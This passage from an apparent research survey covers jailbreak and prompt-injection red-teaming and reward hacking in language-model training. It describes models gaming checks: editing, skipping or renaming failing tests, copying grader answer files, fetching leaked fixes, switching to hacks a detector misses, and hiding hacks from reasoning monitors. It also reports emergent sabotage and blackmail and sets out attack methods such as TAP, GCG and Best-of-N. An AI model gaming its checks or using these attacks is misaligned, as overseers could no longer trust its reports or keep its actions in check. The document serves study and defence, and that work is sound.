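| PAIR | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG | 36% | 67% | not reached | 189.0 |

The safety training made PAIR's attacks about 40 per cent more expensive and template attacks about 15 per cent more expensive, but it made GCG cheaper and more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language and nothing like GCG's odd strings. Template attacks were still the cheapest after the training, at about an eighth of GCG's cost, so a sensible attacker would use them and be little affected by the defence.

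Later training can also undo earlier protection. Templates succeeded on 50 per cent of requests to a version of Tulu 3 trained on written examples of good answers. After two more stages of training, they succeeded on 90 per cent, and the cost of succeeding on half had fallen by about 50 per cent. Developers therefore have to test the final model rather than rely on results from an earlier stage.

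Part of the apparent increase in the computation needed for an attack comes from model size. Breaking half the requests with GCG took 20 times as much computation for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as for a half-billion-parameter one. But the larger model has roughly 15 times as many parameters, so each step takes about 15 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to attack. There was some real improvement too, since GCG's success rate within ten steps fell from 99 to 73 per cent, though the rate for templates fell only from 99 to 94 per cent.

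An attacker may also have done some of the computation in advance. *AutoPI* (2026) compares prompt-injection attackers at equal total computation, including any prior training. Two attackers that had trained or built up a library of strategies broke 43 and 32 per cent of scenarios at their first attempt, while the untrained attacker's starting prompt broke 10 per cent. A test that counted only attempts would miss this earlier work. An attacker needs to do very little of it per target if they can spread it over many targets, or if they download an attacking model that someone else has trained.

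Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers should aim to make attacks require more resources than realistic attackers would spend, and need not aim for perfect robustness. Their figures probably overstate the resources required, because none of the three attacks adapts to the particular defence or runs for more than ten steps.

### Success over repeated attempts

Attempts can be so cheap that an attacker simply keeps going. Best-of-N, with its random alterations, is the simplest case. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models how its success grows. If a random alteration of request $b$ works with probability $p_b$, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts is

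$$F(N) = \big\langle (1-p_b)^N \big\rangle_b$$

where the angle brackets mean an average over requests. Biroli writes $p_b$ as $e^{-E_b}$ and calls $E_b$ the request's barrier. A request with barrier $E$ takes about $e^{E}$ attempts on average. Across requests, the barriers follow roughly a bell curve. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct its mean was 4.4 and its standard deviation 1.76, so a typical request would take about 80 attempts, and one that is two standard deviations harder would take about 2,750.

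Earlier researchers had described the growth in success as a power law, in which the unbroken share, $F$, falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in attempts. Biroli found that the exponent instead rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred. Ten times as many attempts would reduce $F$ by only a fifth at an exponent of 0.1, but by 99 per cent at an exponent of 2. A developer who extended the early trend would greatly underestimate a persistent attacker.

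With parameters fitted on up to 100 alterations per request, the model predicted the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000, with a typical error of about 23 per cent. The best earlier method was off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on another. A developer could therefore estimate the effect of a long attack from a short one. But the hardest requests determine the result when $N$ is large, and a test set contains few of them. Biroli used 400 requests, and once the attack had broken nearly all of them, the curve described only the hardest one.

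The absolute numbers depend heavily on the judge. One automated judge flagged 4.4 per cent of a model's responses as unsafe and another flagged 0.3 per cent. When people checked samples without knowing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with 14 per cent of the first judge's flags and 79 per cent of the second's. The predictions remained accurate with the stricter judge, so the shape of the curve is better established than the number of attempts needed to get a harmful answer. Biroli also tested only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent the words. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from failure, as Kurakin and colleagues' agents do.

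### Hard but not impossible to break

Under Biroli's model, a wider spread of barriers around the same average makes an AI model weaker against a brief attack but stronger against a long one. As a simplified example, suppose every request to model A has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking per attempt. For model B, the chance is 10 per cent for half the requests and 0.001 per cent for the other half. The table gives the share of requests broken.

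| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 55% |

Model B is 50 times worse than model A by the usual measure of one attempt per request. A is still the better choice if the developer can limit attackers to ten attempts. Against an attacker with 10,000 attempts, B protects nearly half the requests and A protects almost none. That advantage is useful only if the requests B protects include the most dangerous ones, and training doesn't guarantee that. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' safety-trained model, the computation needed to break half the requests varied about fivefold between types of harm, and cybercrime requests took much less than harassment requests.

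Limiting the number of attempts therefore adds a great deal to a defence that is hard but not impossible to break. In the test of Gemini 4 Argon, stopping the stronger attacker after 150 attempts would have prevented more than half the failures. A limit is easier to impose on jailbreaks, because the attacker has to query the company's model and the company can watch for repeated refusals. With prompt injection, an attacker can practise on their own copy of the agent and send the victim only the injection that works.

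Making an injection more expensive also deters attackers less if they can reuse it. Suppose a defence raises the cost of a working injection to about $520, ten times the $52 that each success cost in the human red-teaming study. That would deter a thief who expects to take $100 from one person. But if the same injection works on 1,000 people, it costs 52 cents a victim. If the developer blocks it after 50 victims, it costs about $10 a victim, which is still profitable. The thief loses money only if the developer blocks it within the first five victims.

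In the tests that extracted secrets from models, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Ordinary program code that checked each response before the user saw it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits a secret that the developer can specify exactly, but is much harder to write for harmful advice, which can take any wording.

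## Training against reward hacks in reinforcement learning environments

In reward hacking, the model itself finds exploits during training, whereas in the tests described so far, someone outside the model looked for them. If a flaw in the grader lets a wrong answer pass, reinforcement learning trains the model to use the flaw.

A model can learn a hack even if it rarely finds it. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a coding task it can't solve, and one attempt passes because it edits the test file. Under the GRPO formula given earlier, that attempt has an advantage of about 3.9, compared with 1.73 for each success when four of the 16 pass. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one, whether it comes from a real solution or a hack.

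Developers can repair the environment so that a reward hack stops working, or leave it unchanged and penalise the model whenever they detect the hack. Both approaches depend on knowing which hacks are possible.

### Repairing the environment

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026), a report on the Chinese company's newest models, describes a repair procedure in detail. About two-thirds of the training tasks involved coding, and many required the model to fix an old bug in a public software project, which had often published its own fix since then. In early experiments, the model sometimes looked for that fix instead of working one out. It installed a newer version of the software and copied the relevant lines, or read the discussion in which the maintainers had agreed on a solution. Its code passed the tests, so training rewarded it for looking up the answer.

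Xiaomi's engineers deleted build logs, leftover patches and compiled files that could reveal a solution. They also removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access. Then they had a "hack agent" attack every environment. It tried the hacks from the early experiments, searched for others, and found many that the cleanup had missed. The engineers blocked these and ran the agent again, which exposed more. They repeated this until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment.

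The procedure resembles the adversarial training loop, except that each round changes the environment instead of the model's weights. This is an advantage for the leaks it finds, because adversarial training only makes a model less likely to download the published fix, while removing the network connection makes the download impossible.

### What an empty search establishes

An environment may still contain exploits after the hack agent stops finding them, because the agent follows particular instructions and has a limited number of attempts. The model in training searches for much longer. MiMo-V2.6 made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks in every training step, or about 750,000 attempts over 30 steps, and training reinforced whatever scored well. Xiaomi kept auditing the model's attempts throughout training because the model might discover shortcuts that the hack agent had missed.

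The result of a search for exploits also depends heavily on the attacker. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had language models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software bugs. For each task, the attacker wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the project's own fix when both ran on the same inputs.

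| Attacker | Tasks that accepted a patch with different behaviour | Tasks where the difference affected a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing part of the correct fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. When it could see part of the correct fix, the model hacked 28, 29 and 28 tasks, but 35 different tasks in total. Each run missed at least six tasks that the model could hack. A developer who relied on one run by the weaker attacker would have passed 38 of the 49 tasks as sound.

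These rates do not measure the share of graders that would spoil training. The 49 tasks come from only two software projects, and the attacker could see the tests, which a model in training often can't. A patch can also behave differently from the official fix without being wrong. The second column of figures is more cautious, and even there the stronger attacker found a problem in about a fifth of the tasks.

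Rajan also looked at solutions that nobody had written as attacks, taken from a public data set used to train a coding agent. The data set's creators had kept only solutions that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of them alongside the correct fix, and 19.4 per cent gave a different answer from it on a case described in the task. A language model judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong fixes, and a second model's review gave a somewhat higher figure. One of the wrong fixes recognised the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers for them from a prepared table.

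### How much hardening helps

Simple fixes can remove most of the hacking a developer observes. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on long tasks such as cleaning data and analysing logs. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found the grader's list of answers in a folder and copied it. When Thaman removed access to the folder, the model searched the log properly.

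The hardened version of the benchmark restricted which files the models could read, protected the grading files, checked each step and enforced stricter answer formats. The share of attempts with an exploit fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The task completion rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, so the repairs did not noticeably hinder legitimate solutions.

However, the experiment tested finished models, none of which had trained in the hardened environments. If they had, they might have learned to find the remaining weaknesses, because each new exploit would have earned a reward. In this respect the experiment resembles a static test of a jailbreak defence. The benchmark also detects exploits by fixed rules, so it could miss an unfamiliar hack. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models get better at finding subtle exploits.

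A separate comparison kept the exploits the same but made the honest solution harder, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks. A successful honest solution took a median of 23 actions, up from 12. All 13 models hacked more often on the harder tasks. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never hacked on the standard tasks, did so on 1.2 per cent of the harder ones. An increase that small could be chance, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear. A low rate on easy tasks therefore doesn't show that a model will hack as rarely when the honest solution takes more work.

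### When honest work earns too little

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang studied what happens when a model's first hacks fail. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, on programming puzzles and gave them permission to edit the tests. Both models started rewriting the tests almost immediately, but the new tests still contained checks that their code couldn't pass. After about ten training steps they mostly gave this up and tried to solve the puzzles. After about 25 steps they went back to rewriting the tests, now with print statements in place of the checks, and nearly always passed.

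Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they could get from correct solutions. When the puzzles were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and did go back. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could count towards each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. Hacking can therefore fall partway through training just because the model hasn't yet found a version of the hack that works.

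These results make it especially harmful to block a hack with a test that also rejects correct solutions, because such a test reduces the reward for honest work. Rajan found that 61.9 per cent of the extra tests a language model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the correct fix. A second language model, acting as judge, reported that seven hackable tasks had been repaired, but Rajan ran the tests and found that only one had been.

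The developer can solve much of this problem by running each new test on both the correct fix and the wrong patch, and keeping only the tests that accept the fix and reject the patch. In the coding agent's training data, this method produced verified tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches. Each test still blocks only the wrong patch it was written for and others that fail in the same way.

### A hundred rounds of patching

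Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran the cycle of exploits and repairs for much longer. They built 72 simulated environments based on social rules, such as an airline's ticket conditions or the law on drug patents. The model writes a plan for getting the best result under the rules, and a second language model simulates the outcome and scores it. In the airline environment, the model earns points for reaching its destination cheaply. It learned to book a longer journey with a stop at the real destination and skip the last flight, which airlines prohibit.

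After each round, software wrote a patch for every successful loophole and added it to the rules the model saw next. A plan that violated a patch earned no reward. Liu and colleagues had built 32 of the environments by taking real rules and removing amendments that closed known loopholes. The model found 61 per cent of those loopholes without being asked to look for any.

Most training runs lasted ten rounds, but Liu and colleagues extended five of them to 100. Scores mostly peaked early, so later loopholes did not score higher than the first ones. But the model kept finding new loopholes until the end, and many later plans used the same mechanism as before, reworded to comply with the patches. In the patent and credit-card environments, the underlying exploit persisted throughout. Many patches prohibited a particular way of describing or carrying out the exploit without addressing why it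 worked.

Suppose a coding task rewards a model for reducing the number of failed tests, and the model deletes the tests that fail. If a patch prohibits deleting tests, the model can still mark them as "skipped", and if another patch prohibits skipping, it can rename them so that the test program can't find them. Each patch blocks one exploit, but the model can still improve its score by keeping failing tests from running. Running a copy of the tests that the model can't change would prevent all three exploits.

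The design of the experiment partly explains why the search never stopped. A valid plan earned

$$R = \eta + q$$

where $q$ ranks the plan from 0 to 1 against others in the same group. $\eta$ is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. The best valid plan in a group could therefore earn up to 1.5 even if patching had made its actual result poor. An environment that gave no reward once the loophole closed would exert less pressure. The outcomes also came from a language model's simulation of institutions, so the experiment doesn't measure how well real regulators would do. It is better evidence about what happens when patches, here written automatically, follow the visible form of each exploit.

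Liu and colleagues also made the penalties in the rules, such as an airline's confiscation of a passenger's miles, up to 20 times as large. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the known ones. The larger penalties made some strategies less profitable, but the model still had a reason to look for others.

### Penalties for detected hacks

A developer can also penalise hacking directly, which can work well if the detector catches every hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Khalifa, Khan and colleagues trained models on a number puzzle. For example, a model might have to make 26 from 3, 5 and 7, using each number once, and could answer 3 × 7 + 5. The model submits its answer in one file and can also edit a second file containing the test. It can pass without solving the puzzle only by tampering with the files, which a simple comparison with the originals reveals.

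The main test model, Qwen2.5-7B, had first learned from example solutions, about 1.2 per cent of which were hacks. After reinforcement learning without a penalty, it hacked on 96 per cent of puzzles. Deducting between 0.25 and 0.75 from the reward of 1 for each detected hack brought the rate below 20 per cent by the end of training, and the model kept improving at the puzzles. Removing the hacks from the example solutions beforehand worked best.

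The benefit extended to tasks outside the training environment. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the unpenalised model hacked in 38 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests, usually by writing the expected answers into its code. The largest penalty reduced this to 15 per cent, although the detector checked only for file tampering. This is encouraging evidence of wider protection, but the rate remained above the 3 per cent recorded before this training.

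Penalties did much worse with a detector that missed some hacks. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a version of the same puzzle with Qwen3-8B. The model could replace the test with one that always passes, remove the check that each number appears only once, or change the puzzle to an easier one. The detector caught every replaced test but neither of the other hacks. With a penalty, the model completely stopped replacing the test but removed the number check on about 26 per cent of attempts, so a developer who relied on the detector would have recorded no hacking.

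Larger penalties gave much the same result because they didn't reduce the reward for the undetected hack. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of puzzles honestly, and either hack always passes. Honest work earns an average reward of 0.6, and each hack earns 1. A penalty of 1 reduces the detected hack's reward to zero, but the undetected hack still earns 1, and would do so even if the penalty were doubled.

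Ward and colleagues saw the same shift in six simpler environments with a very small model. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and a flawed reward gave extra points for words like "actually" and "indeed". The detector recognised "actually" but not "indeed". With a penalty for detected hacks, the model learned to say that a banana is indeed yellow. Discarding detected hacks from training instead of penalising them also left the model using mostly undetected ones.

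Penalizing a model's written reasoning carries a similar risk. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which accidental pressure on the reasoning made a model less likely to mention its reward hacks but did not make it hack less.

During Xiaomi's training, a language model compared groups of attempts at many of the coding tasks and set the reward to zero if it confirmed that an attempt had used a leaked answer. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent. If that share covers all attempts, 2 per cent would be about 500 per training step. The low figure could mean that hacks were rare, or that the model being trained had switched to hacks the grader didn't recognise. Other evidence partly supports the first explanation. The larger MiMo model's score on DeepSWE, a separate set of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during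 training. Rajan used a language model to check 1,344 passing solutions from DeepSWE's public leaderboard, and it judged only 12 to be wrong. Much of the improvement was therefore probably real, though this doesn't show how often the model hacked in its training environments.

### Gradient routing

Ward and colleagues propose using the detector to decide which part of the network learns from an attempt, without changing the attempt's reward. They freeze the original weights and add two sets of new neurons, one to keep and one to discard. If the detector flags an attempt, only the discard set learns from it, at double strength. Both sets learn from unflagged attempts. After training, the researchers delete the discard set. A flagged hack receives the same reward as an unflagged one, so the reward does not push the model toward hacks that the detector misses.

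On the number puzzle, the model replaced the test on up to 38 per cent of attempts while both sets of neurons were active. After the researchers deleted the discard set, it hardly hacked at all. On a version of the puzzle that couldn't be hacked, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. For comparison, the researchers trained another model with both sets of neurons learning from everything, then deleted one set. That model still hacked on about 22 per cent of attempts, so sending the detected hacks to one set reduced the hacking that remained after deletion.

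The result may depend on which hack the model learns first. In the puzzle, replacing the test already earned full reward, so the model had little incentive to explore other hacks, and they never became common. In some of the simpler environments, the model used undetected hacks throughout training and the method still worked. Ward and colleagues suggest, on evidence they regard as weak, that the discard set learned something general about hacking from the detected examples and so absorbed part of what the model learned from the undetected ones. If detected and undetected hacks have little in common, deleting the discard set may not remove the undetected ones.

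With gradient routing, the model often learned the real task less well than with a penalty, because some of what it learned from honest attempts went into the discard set. If the model hacks on every attempt during training, it also has no honest attempts to learn from. In most experiments, the researchers therefore also trained the model with only the keep set active, usually on tasks that it couldn't hack or with a penalty for detected hacks. Without this extra training, performance on the real task fell almost to zero in two of the six simple environments.

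A larger test trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, but only a fifth of those hacks were labelled. When the researchers later told the model to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 new tasks, while a model trained only on honest attempts cheated on about 30 per cent. Without an instruction to cheat, most of the methods tested kept hacking below about 5 per cent, so the labelled training's advantage was hard to see. Each method had only one training run.

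Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties fail, and did not estimate how often penalties fail in practice. The detectors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with obvious blind spots. A language model that reads the whole attempt might miss fewer hacks, or miss them less predictably, which would make its gaps harder for the model being trained to learn. The experiments show that gradient routing can succeed where a penalty fails, but not that developers should generally prefer it.

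### Retraining a model that has learned to hack

If a developer discovers hacks only after training, they can retrain the model to behave well on those tasks. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) tested this with language models trained on a series of tasks with increasingly serious exploits, beginning with flattery. Some models went on to tamper with their own reward in a later task that they had not trained on. Retraining the models to behave well on the early tasks made the tampering rarer but did not end it.

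MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Models that had learned to hack coding tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. After safety training with ordinary chat prompts, the models behaved well in chat-based tests but still misbehaved on agentic tasks, so a developer who ran only chat-based tests would have missed the problem.

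### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting instead tries to limit what a model learns from a hack that training rewards. The developer adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then removes it when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-7B on programming solutions that passed one visible test by returning a stored answer. During training, they told the model that its code should pass that test and fail on other inputs. When tested without this instruction, the model hacked less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, it solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a hack.

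A likely reason is that the instruction makes the hack less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. Suppose a model chooses between a hack, with probability $p$, and an honest solution, and let $z$ be the log odds of hacking. Training on an example of the hack pushes $z$ upwards in proportion to

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

The push is 0.95 if the model would hack 5 per cent of the time with an ordinary prompt, but only 0.1 if the instruction raises that probability to 90 per cent. Much of the hacking then depends on the instruction, and the model behaves more honestly once the developer removes it.

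This explanation fits most of what Wichers and colleagues found. In four of the five cases where they checked, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent the model from learning it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Instructions on unrelated subjects worked much worse. The exception was the programming experiment with Qwen2-7B, where none of the instructions made the untrained model hack, yet they still worked as inoculation. The simple calculation must therefore be an incomplete explanation.

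The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. Wichers and colleagues also trained a model on arithmetic examples in which the user was always right, which tends to teach a model to agree with users who are wrong. Telling it to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, but telling it to "respond" that way had much less effect. A developer would need to test several instructions to find one that works.

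Those experiments trained models on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, so an instruction to hack also changes what it practises. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the instruction, but performance on the real task fell early in training and only partly recovered. In Ward and colleagues' main experiment, inoculation reduced hacking without eliminating it and left the model worse at the puzzles than gradient routing did.

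Inoculation can also have the more limited aim of letting the model hack but preventing the wider misconduct that MacDiarmid and colleagues observed. They found it more reliable for this than the other remedies they tried. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B on programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that honest solutions would fail. By the end of training, the models hacked almost every time. On tests for behaviour such as blackmail and framing a colleague, models trained with ordinary prompts did worse than models that never learned to hack, but models that had been told hacking was acceptable did about as well. The effect may not always hold, since Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues, in another replication, found no measurable benefit on the models they tested.

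The unwanted behaviour can also return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes versions of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. These models still misbehaved under several other instructions, including a harmless one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that marks bad behaviour with an invented word. When a prompt told the model it was in "quarantine", an ordinary word with a similar meaning, its misalignment score rose from 0.21 to 0.51. "Sandbox" and "simulation" also raised the score. Developers therefore need to test an inoculated model on prompts related to the training instruction as well as ordinary ones.

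### Synthetic documents in place of prompts

Inoculation prompting requires the developer to control the prompts throughout training. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model could learn the same lesson in advance. They generated about 56,000 documents, such as articles describing how reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and ordinary text. They then trained the model on the hackable programming problems without an inoculating instruction.

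The documents led the model to describe hacking more favourably, defend that view when challenged, and approve more often of hacks it had written itself. But once it learned to hack in training, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Average misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in the four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in the five runs without them. Some of the difference was present before the model learned to hack, mostly in the blackmail test, but the result held when the researchers left that test out.

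Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened an existing association between hacking and bad behaviour instead of replacing it. They had more success using documents to create a new association between reward hacking and particular ethical views, which models trained on those documents adopted after learning to hack. Documents can therefore influence what a model learns later, but the model's answers about reward hacking did not reveal that the first documents would have a harmful influence. Adding an inoculating instruction to the prompts could still prevent the wider misconduct in models trained on the first documents, although one of the instructions worked unreliably.

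## What developers report from deployed systems

Companies that sell AI models also train them against attacks and publish some of the results. Their reports cover the largest models and the products built on them, which add filters and other software around the model. Most recent reports concern indirect prompt injection, because agents now read email and web pages for many users.

### Google's attacks on its own model

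Google DeepMind continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how these attacks work and how Google used them to train Gemini 2.5.

The attacker in their threat model can plant text in an email or calendar invitation that Gemini will read. The attacker wants Gemini to send out a private detail from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know this detail or what the user has discussed with Gemini, so the planted text has to work in many different conversations. The attacker can search for effective text by querying the model thousands of times on invented conversations. The attack success rate is the share of new test conversations in which the best text found makes Gemini send out the private detail.

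Shi and colleagues used three adaptive attacks. In TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), a language model writes several versions of an attack, drops the weakest and develops the rest, using only the target's responses. In the actor-critic attack, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that the target will obey. Beam search adds random tokens to a plain request and keeps those that raise this probability. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one of the three succeeded in more than 70 per cent of conversations in every setting. Developing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

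To build the training set, the team had a language model write thousands of new attacks based on successful ones, covering many tools and topics. To get correct responses, they added a warning not to reveal private information, which made the model resist many of the attacks, and discarded any response that still followed the attacker. Gemini 2.5's training used both these examples and reinforcement learning. It included attacks through the email tool but none through the calendar tool.

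The table shows success rates for attacks on passport numbers before and after this training.

| Attack | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 did better in all six comparisons, by an average of 47 percentage points. But an attacker only needs the most effective method, and TAP still succeeded in more than half of the email conversations and nearly all of the calendar ones.

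The TAP results suggest that training on email attacks gave little protection to the calendar tool. The other two attacks don't fit that explanation, because their success rates fell further for the calendar than for email. The comparison also mixes the effect of the training with other differences between the two models. Gemini 2.5 is more capable, and Shi and colleagues think this probably made the reduction smaller for attacks written in ordinary language. They had found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to hijack.

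A static test gave a much more favourable result. The team used 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, all using tools left out of the training. The attacks succeeded 92 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18 per cent on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues write that without the adaptive attacks, they would have concluded that the new model was more robust than it is.

Adaptive attacks are sometimes the weaker test, however. Shi and colleagues also tried eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, such as paraphrasing the retrieved text or asking a second model to look for injections. In eight of 24 cases, attacks developed against the defended model did worse than those developed against the undefended one. They suspect that some defences gave the attack search misleading feedback without making the model safer, much as the brightness threshold had misled gradient attacks on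 MNIST. Developers therefore have reason to test with both kinds of attack.

The warning that helped to produce the training examples was also one of the best defences on its own. With the warning in place, TAP's success rate on the calendar tool was 10.8 per cent for Gemini 2.0, which had no adversarial training. For the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5, the rate was 94.6 per cent without the warning and 6.2 per cent with it. In this test, the warning protected the model far more than the training did. But a model that obeys such a warning may also refuse when the user wants it to send a passport number to a travel agent. The training had no visible drawback of this kind. Gemini 2.5 matched other leading models on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers.

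### OpenAI's browsing agent

In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser after its automated attacker found a new class of prompt injection. The update included a newly trained model and stronger safeguards around it. The attacker had an advantage over outsiders because it could see the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. It learned to lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

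Besides training on the attacks, OpenAI can use records of how they succeeded to find where monitoring failed or where the agent's standing instructions need to change. When the company sees attackers using a technique against its products, it can have the automated attacker imitate it and then train against the results. This resembles the rapid response that Peng and colleagues tested, but OpenAI also tries to find attacks before anyone uses them.

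OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks steadily more difficult and expensive. The company gave no success rates for the December update, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

OpenAI has since published figures for newer models, including results from attacks by GPT-Red. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red found a working attack in 84 per cent of contest scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for people. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks by GPT-Red succeeded about 0.05 per cent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 per cent of the time against two other versions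 of the model.

These are averages over attempts, so they don't show how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Given Sol's average, an attacker with 15 attempts at each task could succeed at least once on anywhere from 3.77 per cent of tasks, if the attacks always work on a few tasks and never on the rest, to about 44 per cent, if every attempt has the same chance.

### One attempt and many

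Some system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, give success rates for repeated attacks. VentureBeat compared the results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6 in two kinds of environment. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the agent controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

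These figures suggest that the scenarios varied a great deal in difficulty. If every attempt had a 17.8 per cent chance of success in every scenario, ten attempts would have broken about 86 per cent of scenarios and 200 would have broken practically all of them, but about a fifth were still unbroken after 200. This is the pattern in Biroli's model, where a wide spread of barriers helps a defence against a long attack. There may have been few scenarios, since 78.6 and 57.1 per cent match 11 and 8 out of 14.

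Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports a larger test by the security company Gray Swan. In each of the test's 37 scenarios, an injection is meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or sending money. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public contests, choosing those that had worked on several models, so they are static attacks developed against other targets. Fable 5.1 ran without Anthropic's special protections against injection but with the classifiers that block dangerous requests and pass some conversations to an older model.

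An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1 per cent of cases with one attempt, 0.7 per cent with ten and 1.0 per cent with 15. The rates for the earlier Opus 5 were 0.4, 3.6 and 4.8 per cent. Screen control was again the weakest area, with a rate of 4.1 per cent for Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3 per cent for coding and zero for other tools. Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate after 15 attempts, at 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. Those models ran as the public uses them, so some may have had extra safeguards and others none.

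The older model that takes over flagged conversations doesn't seem to explain Fable 5.1's low rate of successful attacks. The older model handled 23 per cent of the runs, including about half of those in coding. Anthropic counted one successful attack in its 1,653 runs and four in the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 handled. Five successes are too few to show much about which kinds of attack still work.

The next table puts these results beside the test of Gemini 4 Argon by Kurakin and colleagues, described earlier.

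| Model | What the attacker could do | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Attack an agent that controls a screen, up to 200 times | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% at 200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Try ready-made attacks that had worked on other models | 0.1% at one attempt, 1.0% at 15 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | The same | 9.2% at 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hide instructions in material the agent reads, in OpenAI's own tests | 3.77% of attempts |
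| Gemini 4 Argon | Use teams of agents that revise each attack | 13% at 150 attempts, 34% at 320 |

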